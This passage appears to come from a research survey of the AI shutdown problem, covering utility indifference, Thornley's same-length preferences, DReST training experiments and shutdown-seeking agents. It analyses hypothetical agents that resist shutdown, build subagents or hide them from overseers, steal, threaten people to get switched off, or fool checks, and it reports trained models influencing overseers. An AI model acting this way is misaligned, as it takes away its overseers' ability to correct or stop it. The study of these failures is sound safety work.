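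Theorem 4 still holds in these cases because building the arm doesn't count as a loss. The agent judges its work only by the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the arm removes the bad cases from that group. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help, because after tails the agent would evaluate what it would have received if the arm hadn't pressed the button, which is still nothing. They left the details to later work and suggested that a full solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

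### Patience and incomplete preferences

Thornley's Third Theorem shows what any such solution has to overcome. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and acts. In the trajectory ⟨5, 5⟩, an agent discovers five facts on Monday and five on Tuesday. In ⟨5, shutdown⟩, it discovers five on Monday and people shut it down on Tuesday. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, and ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨6, 3⟩.

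If the agent prefers ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, it must also prefer ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, so it will give up a fact on Monday to avoid being shut down on Tuesday. If it prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, it must also prefer ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 3⟩, so it will give up a fact on Monday to be shut down. If it is indifferent between ⟨5, 5⟩ and ⟨5, shutdown⟩, it will make both sacrifices.

A very patient agent that prefers getting no facts on Monday and 11 later to getting 5 on Monday and 5 later, and that doesn't prefer being shut down, will give up all of Monday's facts to avoid shutdown. Making the agent less patient would also make it less useful.

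The proof assumes Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The slightest improvement to either option breaks exact indifference. Thornley considers six short trajectories in which the agent discovers zero to five facts and six long ones with the same totals. Pairing each short trajectory with each long one gives 36 pairs. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that always wants more facts can be indifferent about at most six of these pairs. In the others, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to change the time of its shutdown.

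People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who can't decide between job offers in two cities usually still can't decide if one employer adds $50 to the salary. Thornley proposes giving agents a much larger gap of this kind. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is how long the agent runs before people shut it down. The agent would prefer five facts in two days to four facts in two days, but would have no preference between five facts in one day and 500 in two.

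*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines "preference" by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Outside simple test environments, agents rarely get to choose how long they will run. People might press the shutdown button at any time, whatever the agent does, so its acts only make each run length more or less likely. Lacking a preference between run lengths therefore need not mean that the agent would resist shutdown at random.

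For such choices, Thornley derives a condition called neutrality from the same-length rule and some further assumptions about competent agents. A neutral agent never gives up anything of value to make one trajectory length more likely than another. In a stronger version, the agent works out how good each act would be given each possible length, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. It ignores how the act affects the probability of each length.

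Suppose in the worked example, a small chance of a press remains even after the agent cuts the wire. If people stop the agent early, complying is worth 0 and cutting the wire is worth −1. If they don't, complying is worth 100 and cutting the wire is worth 99. Cutting the wire is worse in both cases, so a neutral agent complies. For the same reason, it would avoid locking the room, rescheduling the work, and any other act that lowers the payoff in both cases and only improves the agent's chance of staying on, without anyone having to list these acts.

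Neutral agents should also plan better than agents with utility indifference, which have to act as if shutdown won't come. Neutral agents act as if they can't affect when shutdown comes, but they can still prepare for it. For example, the warehouse robot can give early shutdown a lot of weight and finish the small orders before noon.

### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues train agents with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small environment 32 times in a row, and its reward for collecting a coin of value c on run i is

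λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant below 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this trajectory length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one on its first two runs. On the third run, a perfect long trajectory earns a reward of 0.9, and a perfect short one earns about 1.11.

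The agent could earn the most by alternating between trajectory lengths, but it can't see or remember what it chose before. Its best policy is therefore to choose each length half the time and then collect as many coins as it can. Dividing by m removes any advantage the longer trajectory would get from having more coins available. Computing m exactly may take a lot of computation, but a rough estimate is enough.

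In the main experiments, agents moved around grids of up to five by five squares, which contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers used two standard training algorithms and compared DReST agents with agents rewarded only for collecting coins. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the episode length it chose. They measured neutrality by how random that choice was, with 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for always choosing the same one.

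On 200 test grids that did not appear in training, the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64 on usefulness with the two algorithms, and zero on neutrality. The DReST agents scored 0.74 on usefulness with both algorithms, and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely. A neutrality score of 0.75 is still some way from an even split, since an agent that chose one of two lengths 21% of the time would get about that score.

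Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of such grids. On 1,000 test questions, the ordinary version always delayed shutdown to get the larger coin. The DReST version took the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times. They then gave both models 100 questions in which influencing a human overseer would bring a higher expected reward. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%.

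The fall from 91% to 47% is large, but a model that had merely learned to pick between two options at random would also score close to 47%. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. It trains two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 questions from 40 families of tasks, where each option has a definite length. It then tests them on 500 questions in which the models can make a longer trajectory more likely by accepting a lower score at every possible length. This trade always raises the expected score, but a neutral agent would never make it, because it lowers the score at each length.

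| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Questions where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, so they hadn't just become more random. This is good evidence that the training carries over to a kind of choice it didn't include. But neutrality requires that a model never pay, and how close these models come depends on how their answers are selected. They would almost never pay if they always gave their likeliest answer. But language models often pick answers in proportion to their probabilities, and Qwen would then pay about 30% of the time. Over ten independent opportunities, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once.

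Qwen also answered the control questions sensibly. It favored influencing shutdown when that improved the score for every length, and was nearly indifferent when that left the scores unchanged. Llama had learned too broad a rule and was reluctant to influence shutdown even when that was better for every length. Llama therefore hadn't learned exactly the condition that the theory uses, even though an error in that direction sounds safe.

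The questions also list the options and their effects, so the models didn't have to find the options themselves. Cullen and colleagues want to test further in more realistic settings, including Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that these agents have a high "safety tax", meaning that they lose a lot of performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always collects 4. A neutral agent chooses each option half the time, so it collects 3 on average, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it collects as much as possible for each shutdown time. If the larger coin is worth 1,000, the ordinary agent collects 1,000 and the neutral one averages 501. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their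 taxes whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because an agent could maximize its total coins in these grids only by preferring longer trajectories, and they think agents with that preference are liable to resist shutdown. They also expect neutral agents to be useful outside the grids, where an agent usually can't choose the length of its trajectory. Such an agent could still make long-term investments, as a person might if they were sure that nothing they did could change when they would die. They have not tested this yet.

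Thorstad is right about the grids, but the grids probably exaggerate the loss, since most useful work doesn't require an agent to postpone its own shutdown. Some of the loss would remain. If an operator came to switch off an agent two minutes before it finished a day's calculation, the agent wouldn't spend any effort asking for two more minutes, even though most operators would want it to ask.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In an example of Thornley's, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down afterwards, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance of shutdown. If people leave it running, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work has an expected value of $100, and stealing has an expected value of $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not people shut the agent down, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people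 shut it down, and they can then retrain it not to steal. This is much less reassuring when people can't undo what the agent has done.

The coin toss is a problem for neutral agents too. Suppose the agent can receive the coin's reward only if it keeps running. If it builds the arm that presses the button on tails, it receives 10 when it keeps running, instead of an average of 5. When it is shut down early, it receives nothing either way. Under the stronger version of neutrality, the agent builds the arm if doing so takes few enough resources. Thornley accepts that neutral agents have such incentives, but expects them to cause little trouble because the agent has to commit itself before the coin lands. After that, a neutral agent won't spend resources to change whether it is shut down.

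### Agents that want to be shut down

Designers could also make shutdown the agent's goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version by Martin and colleagues, in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

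Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), as Cullen and colleagues summarize it, proposes getting useful work from an agent that wants only to be shut down by making the work a means to shutdown. For example, if the operators will switch the agent off only after it finishes a report, it has a reason to write the report and no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. A flaw in its training is also less worrying than usual, because an agent that escapes its restrictions can be expected to turn itself off, which would alert the operators that the restrictions had failed.

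An agent that wants to be switched off as soon as possible may have a faster way to achieve that than writing the report. Suppose the report takes ten hours, but threatening to delete the company's records gets the agent switched off in ten minutes. The agent will make the threat. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about rewarding an agent too much for shutting down.

Goldstein and Robinson could reply that people can make harm unnecessary by pressing the button at the first sign of trouble. If a rude message is enough to get the agent shut down, it has no reason to delete anything. This reply limits the damage, and it is stronger than any available for an agent that wants to stay on, because people and the agent both want shutdown once the trouble starts. But the agent will then send a rude message immediately and never write the report.

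To get any work out of the agent, the operators have to ignore some of its attempts to get switched off. They might first ignore polite requests, then rude messages, then threats they think are empty. Each refusal blocks one method, but the agent still wants to be switched off. It then looks for the easiest provocation that still works, and the operators can't credibly promise to ignore real damage. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, with the agent trying to cause the button press rather than prevent it. Designers could avoid this by having a machine check the report and switch the agent off automatically, but the agent would then gain by fooling the machine.

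### Whether the patching problem returns

The other two designs also depend on a description of shutdown, and an agent's acts can have effects that the description leaves out.

| Design | What the agent's preferences refer to | An effect left out | Does the agent gain from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Whether somebody presses the button | Subagents that ignore the button | Only if they are easier to build |
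| Utility indifference | Whether somebody presses the button | Which events lead to a press | Yes |
| Same-length preferences | When people shut the agent down | Work that continues after shutdown | Yes, if it values that work |
| Shutdown-seeking | Whether it is shut down | What it does to people first | Yes, if harm is faster than work |

The last column matters most because an agent with a patched goal gains from avoiding shutdown, so it has a reason to search for whatever its designers left out. The agent that wrote the machinery's software had no such reason, because it didn't care whether the machinery kept running. It left out the stop function to save a little time, and it would write stoppable software if its designers made that the easiest kind to write. Gaps like this are ordinary engineering problems, and designers have a fair chance of closing them.

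Same-length preferences can leave a more serious gap. Suppose the fact-finding agent from Thornley's example cares how many facts anyone ever discovers, including after its own shutdown. It can create a subagent that will continue the work if people shut the agent down. In the terms of the worked example, suppose building the subagent reduces the value by 5, and the subagent completes 90% of the task's value after an early shutdown. An early shutdown is then worth 85 to the agent instead of 0, and running to the end is worth 95 instead of 100. Under the stronger version of neutrality, 85 + 95 beats 0 + 100, so the agent builds the subagent to keep its work going, even though it doesn't care when it is shut down.

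A reply published with the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that the preference structure alone gives no guarantee here. It adds that an agent would most easily make subagents by copying itself, and the copies would be neutral too, whereas making a capable agent with different preferences would probably require a new training process. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide its subagents in order to delay its own shutdown, so people would probably notice them.

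Both points help, but neither fully solves the problem. A copy that is neutral about its own shutdown may keep working when people shut down only the original. The agent may also have a different reason to hide the subagent. If people would remove the subagent once they found it, hiding it protects the 90 it would produce after an early shutdown. Hiding it is then a gain for a given trajectory length, so neutrality doesn't rule out giving something up to do it.

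Designers could instead train the agent to care only about what happens before it is shut down. It would then have no reason to leave a subagent behind, but it would also have no reason to make a half-built wall safe before stopping. Benavoli and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when they treat shutdown as part of an assistance game. They split each act into two parts, whether the agent shuts down and what else it does, and require preferences about each part to be independent of the other. This is reasonable for a program that can stop at any moment, but a builder's best next action depends on whether it is about to stop.

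Another repair is to count the agent as shut down only when all its subagents have stopped, much as Carey and Everitt's causal definition does. A surviving subagent would then make the trajectory longer, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to create one for that purpose. But this makes the proposal less simple. According to Cullen and colleagues, Thornley expects same-length preferences to be easier to train than full alignment partly because trainers can easily observe a trajectory's length. Under the wider definition, trainers would have to find every process the agent had started. If they missed one, they would reward the agent for a short trajectory when it had chosen a long one.
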